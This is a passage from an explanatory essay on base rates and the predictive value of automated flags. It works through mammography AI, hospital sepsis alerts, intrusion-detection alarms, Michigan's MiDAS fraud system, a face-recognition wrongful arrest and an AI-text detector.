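The drop from 71% to 39% also doesn't measure how much harm the AI's silence does in a real clinic. The study classified the AI's verdict as negative in 20 cases, and 14 of those women had cancer. In ordinary screening, hardly any of the women such software passes have cancer. A reader who responded to silence in the way that is best in the clinic would therefore have done badly on this test. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also warns that test sets full of cancers may make readers more vigilant than usual.

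In practice, radiologists rely on the absence of an alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that they spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. Some of the difference may be because the images tagged as normal were easier to read. The researchers also calculated that if radiologists had relied on the AI completely and left the mammograms tagged as normal unread, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group screened without AI.

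A randomised trial of about 106,000 women also supports this. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, with the same specificity of 98.5%. Readers in the AI group may well have missed some cancers because the software missed them. If so, the software still helped them catch more cancers than it caused them to miss.

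### Who believes false flags, and who dismisses true ones?

People seem most likely to believe a false flag when they have seen few outcomes and can't easily judge the case themselves. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans as unremarkable. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on those scans, the figure fell to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

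That kind of experience is skill at reading scans, which is no substitute for knowing how often a particular system is wrong. The mammogram readers had plenty of skill and still missed the cancers that the AI missed. A skilled reader can examine a specific finding and reject it when the AI raises a flag, but has to search the whole image when the AI flags nothing.

A short run of good results can also mislead people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Ten correct answers in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because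 a system that is wrong a quarter of the time would produce such a run about once in 18 attempts.

In these experiments, people dismissed true flags when they knew that most alarms were false and either couldn't check them or were too busy to. Those who could check easily did so, and they seldom believed false alarms or ignored true ones. A clerk who has opened thousands of flags is therefore unlikely to think that the next one has a 90% chance of being fraud. She is more likely to close it without reading the file, particularly on a busy day, which is a mistake if a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a needless check.

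The clerk's experience also applies only while the filter and the payments stay the same. Hall reports a warning from Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial accompanied the mammography study, that even experienced readers who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change after a software update. The same can happen when the cases change. If the bank moves its veteran clerk to the stream where 20% of payments are fraudulent, the flags will look the same, but 92% of them will now be true. She will find that out within a day if she opens them, but if she has learned from years of false flags to close them unread, she may keep dismissing frauds for a long time.

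## Which base rate applies, and has the machine already used it?

So far the bank's clerk has had one obvious base rate to use, the share of frauds in her stream of payments. Most real cases belong to several groups at once, and each group has its own base rate. The machine's output may also already reflect one of those rates.

### One patient with three base rates

Suppose a hospital's software checks every inpatient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It flags 80% of the patients who have sepsis and 8% of those who don't, so its likelihood ratio is 10. One morning it flags a woman on the surgical ward whose doctor suspected sepsis the night before.

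| Group she belongs to | Base rate of sepsis | Chance of sepsis after the flag |
|---|---|---|
| All inpatients | 1% | 9% |
| Patients on her ward | 5% | 34% |
| Patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis | 20% | 71% |

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) describes how you can classify the same case in several ways, and how its probability depends on which classification you choose.

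The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. That seems to favour the 20% figure, since the 1% figure leaves out everything the doctor noticed. But narrower groups soon have too few cases for reliable statistics. Suppose the ward had only 20 suspected cases last year, and two of those patients had sepsis. The true rate for such patients could easily be anywhere from 1% to 32%, which puts the chance of sepsis after a flag anywhere from 11% to 82%. You also can't work out the rate among suspected patients on the ward from the 5% rate on the ward and the 20% rate among suspected patients. It could even be below 5%, if surgeons there suspect sepsis after every operation.

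Narrowing the group can also change how strongly a flag indicates sepsis. The software probably uses the same temperature and heart rate that worried the doctor. Many suspected patients without sepsis also have a fever, so the software will raise more false alarms among them. If it flags 84% of the suspected patients who have sepsis and 28% of those who don't, its likelihood ratio in that group is 3, and the woman's chance of sepsis is 43% instead of 71%. A doctor who combined the 20% base rate with the original ratio of 10 would count the fever twice, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did with evidence that both they and an AI had.

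So the hospital should measure the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the same group. Better still, it could look up past flags for patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis and count how many of those patients had it.

Counting can also settle some disagreements between models. If one model gives a thousand patients a 10% chance of sepsis and another gives the same patients 30%, the hospital can count how many turn out to have it. Whatever the count, at least one model will be wrong by 10 percentage points or more. The hospital can't settle the disagreement with a single patient, because either outcome is compatible with both estimates.

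### Why careful operators get worse warnings

Anything that removes or adds real cases before the machine sees them changes the base rate. Suppose the bank installs a simple rule that blocks eight of the ten frauds in every 10,000 payments before they reach the filter. The filter will now flag about two frauds and still flag 200 harmless payments, so its predictive value falls from 4.3% to 0.9%. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate haven't changed. (In practice the hit rate would probably fall too, because the frauds that get past the first rule are likely to be the subtler ones.)

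Screening can also raise the base rate for the next stage of review. An investigator who receives only the 209 flagged payments should start from 4.3% rather than the bank's overall 0.1%.

The operator may be the one doing the earlier screening. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, point out that people who control a process change how often dangerous events occur, and so change how likely a warning is to be correct. For example, two operators might run identical chemical plants, each with a warning system that has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the bank's filter. The careless operator lets the pressure get too high in 100 hours out of 1,000, and the careful one in only 10.

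| | True warnings | False warnings | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operator | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| Careful operator | 9 | 20 | 31% |

A careful operator prevents most of the events that would have made her warnings true but can't prevent false warnings, so a larger share of the warnings she gets are false. Meyer and Bitan also demonstrated this effect in an experiment in which people controlled a process.

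A manager who reads the logs might think that the careful operator's system is faulty, or that the careless operator makes better use of his. The careful operator also has more reason to start ignoring her warnings, since more than two thirds of them are false. If she does, she may let more dangerous events through, and a larger share of her warnings will then be correct.

A hospital or bank therefore can't simply use another site's predictive value, even if the software and customers are the same, because that value also depends on the other site's staff.

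### Is it fair to judge a person by a group's base rate?

A person can have a correct base rate and still have reasons not to use it. In the cab problem, 85% of the city's cabs are Green. Without a witness, we would conclude that the cab in the accident was probably Green, but many people would think it wrong to make the Green company pay for that reason alone. Lawyers use the term "naked statistical evidence" for figures about a group that nothing connects to the particular event.

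In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the example of a rodeo that some spectators enter without paying. In one version, only 10 of the 1,000 people there have paid. A spectator picked at random is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, yet it seems unjust for a court to hold him liable without any evidence about what he did.

One objection is that the court would have to choose a reference class, and the choice could decide the case. For example, the spectator might also belong to a club whose members nearly all paid. *The Specific Evidence Rule* goes further and rejects the "wholesale approach" to decisions on which the use of reference classes depends. It also argues that a court can't escape the problem by narrowing the class to a single member, because generality is what makes reference classes scientific, and a class of one isn't general. The paper connects the demand for specific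 evidence with personal autonomy, presumably because people choose for themselves whether to pay, so one spectator shouldn't have to answer for what the others chose.

There is also a moral objection to using base rates for some groups in particular. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, described how a white woman at his club in Washington handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so she may have had the base rates right. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so she could have seen that he wasn't one. Better use of the evidence would have prevented her mistake, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because he would have had good reason to resent being taken for an attendant even if the attendants had worn ordinary clothes.

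Defenders of base rates can reply that leaving one out isn't neutral, because it amounts to treating guilt and innocence as equally likely before the flag. A clerk who does this with the bank's filter will think each of the 200 innocent customers it flags is 98% likely to be a fraudster. When a flag is for something rare, the base rate is usually the flagged person's best defence. The objections are strongest in cases like the rodeo, where the base rate is high and there is little other evidence.

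Another reply is that all evidence depends on generalisations. The witness's 80% reliability in the cab problem comes from a series of tests, and the filter's hit rate comes from other people's payments. But the witness would probably have said something else if the cab had been Green, whereas the city would have had the same share of Green cabs whichever cab hit the victim. In this respect, a flag is more like the witness than like the base rate.

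Perhaps the most useful reply is to separate belief from action. A judge can accept that a spectator is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher and still refuse to hold him liable, because she thinks courts should require evidence specific to the defendant. The law can also allow a base rate for one purpose, such as deciding whom to investigate, and forbid it for another.

The bank can sometimes leave a sensitive group out of its estimates without making its decisions worse. Suppose half of its customers live in a district where 0.15% of payments are fraudulent, and half in one where 0.05% are. A flagged payment has a 6.3% chance of being fraudulent in the first district and a 2.2% chance in the second. The clerk opens a payment if the chance is above 2% and freezes the account if it is above 50%, so she opens both payments and freezes neither account. Using the customer's district would make her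 estimates more accurate without changing what she does. If her threshold for opening a payment were 4%, knowing the district would lead her to open only the first payment, and the bank would have to decide whether treating the two districts alike was worth making less accurate decisions.

### What does the machine leave for the person to add?

A person who has chosen a base rate still has to find out whether the machine has already used one. *Decisionalizing the problem of reliance on expert and machine evidence* (Biedermann and Lau, 2024) separates the strength of the evidence from the prior probability. In its main example, an examiner, perhaps using software, reports how strongly a fingermark supports the proposition that a suspect left it. The judge or jury supplies the probability of that proposition based on everything else they know.

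Suppose the similarities between the mark and the suspect's finger have a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If any of 10,000 people could equally well have left the mark, the suspect is only about 9% likely to have left it. If other evidence has narrowed the field to two people, he is 99.9% likely to have left it. The examiner's report is the same in both cases, so the examiner would mislead people by turning it into a probability without knowing the other evidence. Biedermann and Lau add that using such a report doesn't commit anyone to a verdict. A jury may give weight to a report that the defendant left a mark on the murder weapon without deciding that he is the murderer.

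A person who receives a plain yes-or-no flag also has to supply the base rate. The designers may have had one in mind when they chose the cut-off, but the flag doesn't include it. A probability score, by contrast, is calibrated if about 40% of the cases scored at 40% are real, and so on for other scores. This can only be true for a particular population with a particular base rate, so a calibrated probability already contains a prior, and the person reading it needs to know which population that prior comes from.

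### Correcting a score for a new base rate

The prior in a score often comes from a training set whose class proportions are very different from those in the real world. If only one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model trained on ordinary payments has very few frauds to learn from, so engineers often train it on equal numbers of fraudulent and harmless payments. *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008), which is about identifying quasars (very bright and distant galactic cores) in data from the Gaia space telescope, explains that roughly equal numbers help the algorithm find the boundaries between classes. But the algorithm then calculates its scores as if quasars were as common as stars.

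The correction is simple. You divide out the old prior and multiply in the new one:

corrected odds = score's odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of healthy and ill patients gives someone a 90% chance of having a disease that affects 1% of patients. A 90% chance is odds of 9:1. Dividing these by the training set's prior odds of 1:1 gives the likelihood ratio of the patient's data, which is 9. By Bayes' rule, multiplying that ratio by the real prior odds of 1:99 gives corrected odds of 9:99, or a probability of about 8%.

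| Score from a model trained on balanced data | If prevalence is 10% | If it is 1% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) warns that without this correction, a model classifies cases from the over-represented class more accurately, but its overall accuracy almost always falls. The correction keeps patients ranked in the same order, so it doesn't make the model any better at telling ill patients from healthy ones.

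The same problem can make a test of the software misleading. In an example in *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021), the test set had 122 benign and 105 malignant cases, so 46% were malignant. If software had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, 89% of its flags would be right on those cases, but only 8% would be right at a prevalence of 1%. To estimate a figure for the true population from training examples, the paper weights each one by its class's share of the population divided by that class's share of the training data. With balanced training data and a prevalence of 1%, each malignant example would count for 0.02 and each benign one for 1.98.

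These corrections assume that the disease shows itself in the same way even if it becomes more or less common, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) states. If the model was trained on severe cases at a specialist hospital and now reads scans from a local clinic with milder cases, changing the prior won't correct its scores. Nor will it fix scores that were badly calibrated to begin with. In either case, the clinic needs to check the scores against its own patients.

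Engineers can distort a score in a similar way by building how much each kind of error matters into the training, commonly by penalising mistakes on one class more heavily than mistakes on the other. Gans (2026) gives the formula for this method in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. If the bank penalises mistakes on frauds 50 times as heavily, the model should report odds 50 times too high. A payment with a 4.3% chance of being fraud would get a score of 69%.

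That score is useful if the clerk simply acts on anything above 50%, because a score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 1 in 51, the right threshold for these costs. She will go wrong if she reads the score as a probability. She will also go wrong if she knows the costs and applies the 2% threshold to the score, because the bank has already built the cost of a missed fraud into it. She will then be counting that cost twice and opening payments with only about a 1-in-2,500 chance of being fraudulent.

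In theory, she could divide the odds by 50 and recover the true probability. Gans argues that this may not work in practice, because weighting the errors can also change what the model learns. Engineers usually add controls that stop a model from making its scores too extreme. Combined with the weights, these controls can give quite different cases nearly the same score, and no later correction can separate them. He therefore generally favours training a model to give calibrated probabilities and applying the error weights afterwards. But he makes an exception where people find it too hard to apply the right threshold themselves, since building it into the model may then produce better decisions.

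### Discounting for rarity twice

Someone who has learned about base-rate neglect can easily make the opposite mistake and count the base rate twice. Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 40% chance of having a disease that affects 1% of patients. Her doctor knows the disease is rare, so he adjusts the score with Bayes' rule. He multiplies odds of 2:3 by prior odds of 1:99 and gets 0.7%.

The model's 40% estimate already accounted for the disease being rare. Getting there from a base rate of 1% takes a likelihood ratio of 66, so the patient's data must have been strong evidence. In Grether's equation, the doctor is giving the prior a weight of 2 instead of the correct 1. If he treats anyone with more than a 2% chance of having the disease, he will send her home.

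But 0.7% would have been the right answer if the 40% had come from a model trained on balanced data. The screen shows the same number in both cases, and the doctor can't use Bayes' rule to tell them apart. He needs to know which population the score is calibrated for. If the supplier can't tell him, the hospital can check 50 past patients who scored about 40%. If the score is calibrated for the hospital's patients, about 20 of them will have had the disease. If it is calibrated for a balanced population, probably none will.

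Whether to adjust for a narrower reference class also depends on whether the model has already used it. Suppose the model is calibrated for the hospital as a whole, but the disease affects 5% of patients on this ward. If the ward isn't one of the model's inputs, the doctor should raise the 40% to about 78%, provided the disease looks the same there as elsewhere. If it is, he should leave the score unchanged.

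### Can a skewed model change what people think is common?

Operators rarely see the data a model learned from. Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when people use a model whose training data overrepresents a rare disease. They recruited 46 lay people in Britain to judge whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that don't point clearly to any one of the three. The instructions described the cold as the "most prevalent human disease", influenza as "common" and dengue as "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

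For each patient, the participants chose a disease, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. They judged 60 patients with each of two models, in random order. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on data in which about nine in ten cases were dengue. The participants didn't know this.

The table shows the odds of choosing dengue instead of a cold, calculated from the odds ratios that the researchers report. (An odds ratio is the factor by which something multiplies the odds.)

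| | Before advice | After advice | Effect of advice (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Skewed model | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.58 |

Advice from the balanced model made people less likely to choose dengue, and advice from the skewed model made them more likely to. The two effects differed by an odds ratio of 2.00 (p < 0.001).

The participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice about each patient, changed too. As they worked through the patients, their odds of choosing dengue fell with the balanced model (an odds ratio of 0.90 for each unit of trial in the analysis) and rose with the skewed one (0.90 × 1.23, or about 1.11). Participants using the skewed model had begun to see dengue more often themselves, and weren't just deferring to the machine. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the skewed model amplified the participants' own base-rate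 neglect.

That is one possible explanation, but the participants may also have been learning. If an AI keeps diagnosing dengue, a participant could reasonably wonder whether these patients come from a place with an outbreak. Someone who concludes this has replaced the stated base rate with a new one, rather than given the stated rate too little weight. Von Felten and colleagues mention another possibility, anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has just seen.

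It is also hard to say how much neglect there was to amplify. The researchers thought that participants showed little neglect of dengue's rarity at the start, because participants chose it less often than a cold. But the regression implies that participants chose dengue for about a quarter of patients before any advice. That is far too many for a disease with six locally acquired cases in Europe, when the symptoms fit a cold about as well.

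But the patients didn't match the stated base rates either. In the balanced condition, the three diseases were about equally common, so a participant who never chose dengue because it was described as "very rare" would have misdiagnosed about a third of the patients. The base rates were also described only in words, so they can't be used to calculate a correct answer.

The p-values make the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. The study had only 46 participants, and the analysis treated their thousands of answers as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be alike. The comparisons of how often people chose each disease were exploratory, because the researchers had changed their planned analysis. The reported p-value for the drift is 0.003, but the test statistic gives about 0.015. The researchers also designed the study so that both models' diagnoses were wrong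 for half of the patients. On ordinary test cases, the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the skewed model 73%.

In the planned part of the analysis, people mostly resisted the skewed model. When they had first chosen the wrong disease and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the skewed one. The researchers count this as relying too little on the AI. Some of this resistance may have been sensible, since a person who believes dengue is very rare should hesitate to accept yet another diagnosis of it. People can apparently reject most of a model's advice and still pick up beliefs from it about what is common.

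Von Felten and colleagues recommend balanced training data, but a model trained on equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue has the wrong base rates for Europe. If one patient in 10,000 with these symptoms had dengue, a 90% score for dengue from such a model would mean roughly a 0.2% chance of dengue. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the true proportions or corrected for them, so we can't tell from it whether such a model's advice would have moved people closer to the stated base rates than the balanced model's advice did.

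## What has happened where people act on automated flags at work?

In most of the experiments, researchers knew which cases were real and could choose how common they were. At work nobody chooses the base rate, and people may act on false flags for several reasons. Acting on flags may be a sensible precaution even when their predictive value is low. Reviewers may overestimate how likely a flag is to be right. Their employer may also give them no time to check a flag or no power to reject it. Only the overestimate can be base-rate neglect, and workplace records rarely show what people believed.

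It also matters how soon people find out whether a flag was right. A nurse who responds to a sepsis alert usually learns within days whether the patient had sepsis. A police officer who arrests the wrong man may not find out for weeks, and a teacher who fails a student for using AI may never find out.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the first higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports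 that the model had a hit rate of 33%, a false-alarm rate of 17% and a predictive value of 12%.

Staff using those alerts would have seen about seven false alarms for every true one, more because the alerts were weak evidence than because sepsis was rare. Their likelihood ratio was just under 2, so an alert raised the chance of sepsis only from 7% to about 12%. At the same base rate, alerts as strong as the flags from the bank's filter would have been right 77% of the time.

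The model may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the prescription adds little to what she knows.

Epic had reported much better performance. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A different definition changes which patients count as real cases, and therefore the base rate, the hit rate and the predictive value of the same alerts.

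Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the health systems, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios in the table are approximate because they come from rounded rates.

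| Health system | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 15 | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one everywhere. At the same hit rate, the old version's predictive value was between 7% and 14%. But about three-quarters or more of the new version's alerts were still wrong. MetroHealth's alerts were about three times as strong evidence of sepsis as Oregon's, but they were right less often because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

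The model did worst at the two specialist centres, in Michigan and Oregon, which had the highest rates of sepsis. The researchers suggest that patients there had more complex illnesses, and that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in hospital. The difference between sites supports Trevethan's objection to treating hit rates and false-alarm rates as fixed properties of a test. A hospital that combined MetroHealth's likelihood ratio with Oregon's base rate would expect about half of its alerts to be right, but about a quarter of Oregon's were.

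All these figures count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, and an alert counts as true only if sepsis begins within 12 hours, the predictive value falls to between 3% and 5%. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports a similar gap in three Boston-area hospitals. About 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4% of alerts were true. A doctor who hears that "14.5% of alerts are right" and applies this to the alert in front of her will overestimate the risk, even if she understands Bayes' rule perfectly, because 14.5% is the predictive value for patients, not alerts.

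The Boston data also include a surprise about age:

| Age | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 14% |

Sepsis was ten times as common among the older patients, but their alerts were right less often. The likelihood ratio of an alert was about 44 for a young patient and about 2 for an older one. Presumably many older patients have abnormal test results and vital signs whether or not they have sepsis, so they cross the alert threshold easily. A doctor who dismissed an alert for a 25-year-old because sepsis is so rare at that age would be right about the base rate but reach the wrong conclusion, because she would be underrating the alert as evidence.

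Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. In the four health systems, an eight-hour mute would have cut the number of alerts substantially but left most of them false, and the researchers recommend muting. Tuttle and colleagues are more worried, because the model's ability to rank patients fell almost to chance when they simulated an eight-hour mute. Early false alarms had probably silenced later alerts that correctly predicted sepsis. But the Boston hospitals were running the model without showing staff its scores. If staff had seen the first alert, a nurse might have watched the patient more closely, and muting the second would then have done less harm than in the simulation.

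These results show that the alerts had a low predictive value. None of them is evidence of base-rate neglect, because the researchers didn't ask doctors or nurses how likely they thought sepsis was after an alert. A hospital may also reasonably tolerate a low predictive value. If the next step is for a nurse to look at the patient, four to eight visits for each case of sepsis could be worthwhile.

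Some evidence suggests that responding to such alerts helps. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of a rival system, TREWS, that covered 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for other differences. However, the study did not randomise response times, so patients who got a prompt response may have differed in other ways, such as having more obvious symptoms.

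How often doctors reject alerts doesn't show what they believe either. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that physicians typically override about half of the older, rule-based warnings about things like drug interactions. That could be too many, too few or about right, depending on how many of those warnings they should have overridden.

### Axelsson's argument about computer security

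Security staff face a much lower base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out what this means for software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. It uses a small hypothetical network where each day brings a million log records and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million.

If the software catches all 20 intrusive records and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, it will produce 20 true alarms and about 10 false ones, for a predictive value of 66%. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records at the same false-alarm rate, the predictive value drops to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the predictive value falls to about 2%, even if the software never misses an intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what intrusion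 detection can do, and he doubted that some kinds of detector could ever achieve a low enough rate.

Axelsson expected a security officer to lose faith in the alarms once about half of them were false. Nobody had tested this on security staff, so he relied on research about people who run power stations, mills and ships. The air traffic controllers described earlier showed no cry-wolf effect when about 45% of their warnings were false, so he may have been too pessimistic about people who can check alarms easily.

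The paper is mostly about arithmetic, despite its title. An officer who stops answering alarms because 98% of them are false isn't neglecting the base rate, though she may be wrong to ignore them if an intrusion would do serious harm.

### What security analysts see now

Axelsson predicted that the problem would get worse, because faster computers would log more data without a matching rise in intrusions. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the problem at an American supercomputing centre that logged 115 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022, with daily totals from 24,000 to 134,000. The security team had nine members, so even 24,000 alerts a day would come to about 2,700 each. From 2020, software handled some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the address responsible.

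How many of the alerts were right depends heavily on what counts as a real case:

| What counts as a real case | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| A successful attack | 0.01% |
| A successful or attempted attack | At least 27% |
| Any event that correctly matched a rule | At least 76% |

The last row includes what analysts call benign triggers, which are accurate alerts that require no action. These made up 49% of the alerts. For example, software may correctly report that a computer is running an outdated program, but the organisation knows this and needs the program for an old system.

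A researcher who wants to know whether the rules work might use the definition in the last row, while an analyst deciding whether to wake her boss at night needs the one in the first. Some teams choose a fairly strict definition. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a security company that counts an alert as true only if it led to an incident report for the customer, which generally requires that at least one step of an attack succeeded.

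Counting alerts also gives a misleading idea of how many attacks there were. In November 2021 someone broke into one of the centre's servers through a badly configured database, then used the server to scan other networks and guess passwords. That one attack set off about 1,100 alerts. The centre suffered only 11 successful attacks during the whole period, and the network alerts could not have detected four of them. An analyst who took the absence of an alert to mean that there was no attack could be right almost every time and still miss more than a third of the successful attacks.

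(These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and they leave out alerts from other tools. A bank's security team might well see a different mixture.)

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners, in which 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and only two disagreed. The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven security teams, who attributed most false positives to benign triggers, which are correct alerts about something harmless. This may explain an earlier finding that puzzled academics, in which analysts said that false positives were not a major problem. Those analysts may not have counted such alerts as false.

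These analysts evidently know that most alerts don't matter, so they aren't neglecting the base rate. They may instead give it too much weight, as may have happened in the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target. Target's new detection software found malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card details. The security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. That seems plausible, but without a record of what the team thought, we can't tell whether they judged it false or never properly considered it.

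Employers can make this worse by judging analysts partly on how many tickets they close, as some security teams do, because the quickest way to close a ticket is to dismiss the alert as false. An analyst who knows exactly how likely an alert is to be real may still close it too soon if her manager counts tickets. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, proposes tracking the share of alerts on which nobody makes any decision. That would help separate alerts that analysts rejected from alerts they never got to, though a hurried rejection would still count as a decision.

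When attacks are rare, analysts also get little practice at recognising them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people learned to judge simulated alarms. In training, 52% of the alarms were true for one group and 12% for another. Everyone then judged the same set, in which 32% were true. The group that had seen more true alarms caught more of the threats and mistook fewer false alarms for threats.

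If the two groups had differed only in how readily they said "threat", the group that caught more threats should also have raised more false alarms. It did not, so training with more true alarms seems to have made people better at telling threats from false alarms. An analyst who has seen thousands of false alarms and three attacks may know the base rate well but have only a vague idea of what an attack looks like.

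In another experiment described in the same paper, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found that knowing the particular network improved people's decisions more than general expertise did. That makes sense if half of all alerts are benign triggers, since only someone who knows the organisation can tell that an odd event is routine.

### When a false flag becomes an accusation

A security analyst who wrongly believes an alert wastes an hour, but when police, benefits offices or universities wrongly believe a flag, most of the harm falls on an innocent person, and the reviewer may never hear about the mistake.

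In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had compared a still from the shop's security video with a database of photographs and matched it to his old driving licence photo. The police put his picture in a photo lineup, and a security contractor picked him out. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

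A search through a large database can produce false matches even if the software is very accurate. Suppose the software compares the thief's image with 10 million photographs and falsely matches one innocent person in a million. It will return about ten innocent people, plus the thief if his picture is in the database. Each match then has at most about a 9% chance of being right, before the police consider any other evidence.

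The contractor had seen the theft only on video. The software matched Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and she then compared his photograph with the same man. The lineup may have looked like independent confirmation, but treating her choice as a second piece of evidence counts the same resemblance twice.

The public record doesn't show how likely the detective thought it was that Williams was guilty, so we can't tell whether he neglected the base rate. The document reporting the match stated that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. That June, Detroit's police chief said that the software used on its own would identify the wrong person about 96% of the time. So people in the department knew that a match had low predictive value, but the department's procedures allowed an arrest based on a weak match followed by a weak lineup. Under a 2024 settlement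 of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition match, or because of a lineup that directly follows one.

From 2013 to 2015, a computer system called MiDAS looked for discrepancies in Michigan unemployment claims and, in many cases, decided without human review that the claimant had committed fraud. The state demanded repayment and added penalties of up to four times the amount. The unemployment agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic decisions and found that 93% were wrong.

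A predictive value of 7% might have been tolerable if an official had then read each flagged file. Instead, the system sent claimants a questionnaire and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. Many never saw it because it went to an online account they had stopped using. Honest claimants who had found work had as much reason as dishonest ones to stop checking their accounts, so not replying was very weak evidence of fraud.

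Nobody reviewed those cases, so a reviewer's mistaken belief can't have caused the errors. The agency also looked at about 31,000 fraud decisions in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. That is much lower than 93%, but the staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so we can't credit them with the whole difference. We also can't tell from this figure why they were wrong so often. They may have overestimated how common fraud was, trusted the system too much or had too little time.

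Teachers often can't find out whether software that detects AI-written text has flagged an essay correctly, even if they have time to investigate. OpenAI released such a detector in January 2023 and reported that it flagged 26% of AI-written text and 9% of human-written text, a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. At those rates, a flag would be right 24% of the time if AI wrote one essay in ten, and 74% of the time if AI wrote half. OpenAI withdrew the detector six months later because of its low accuracy.

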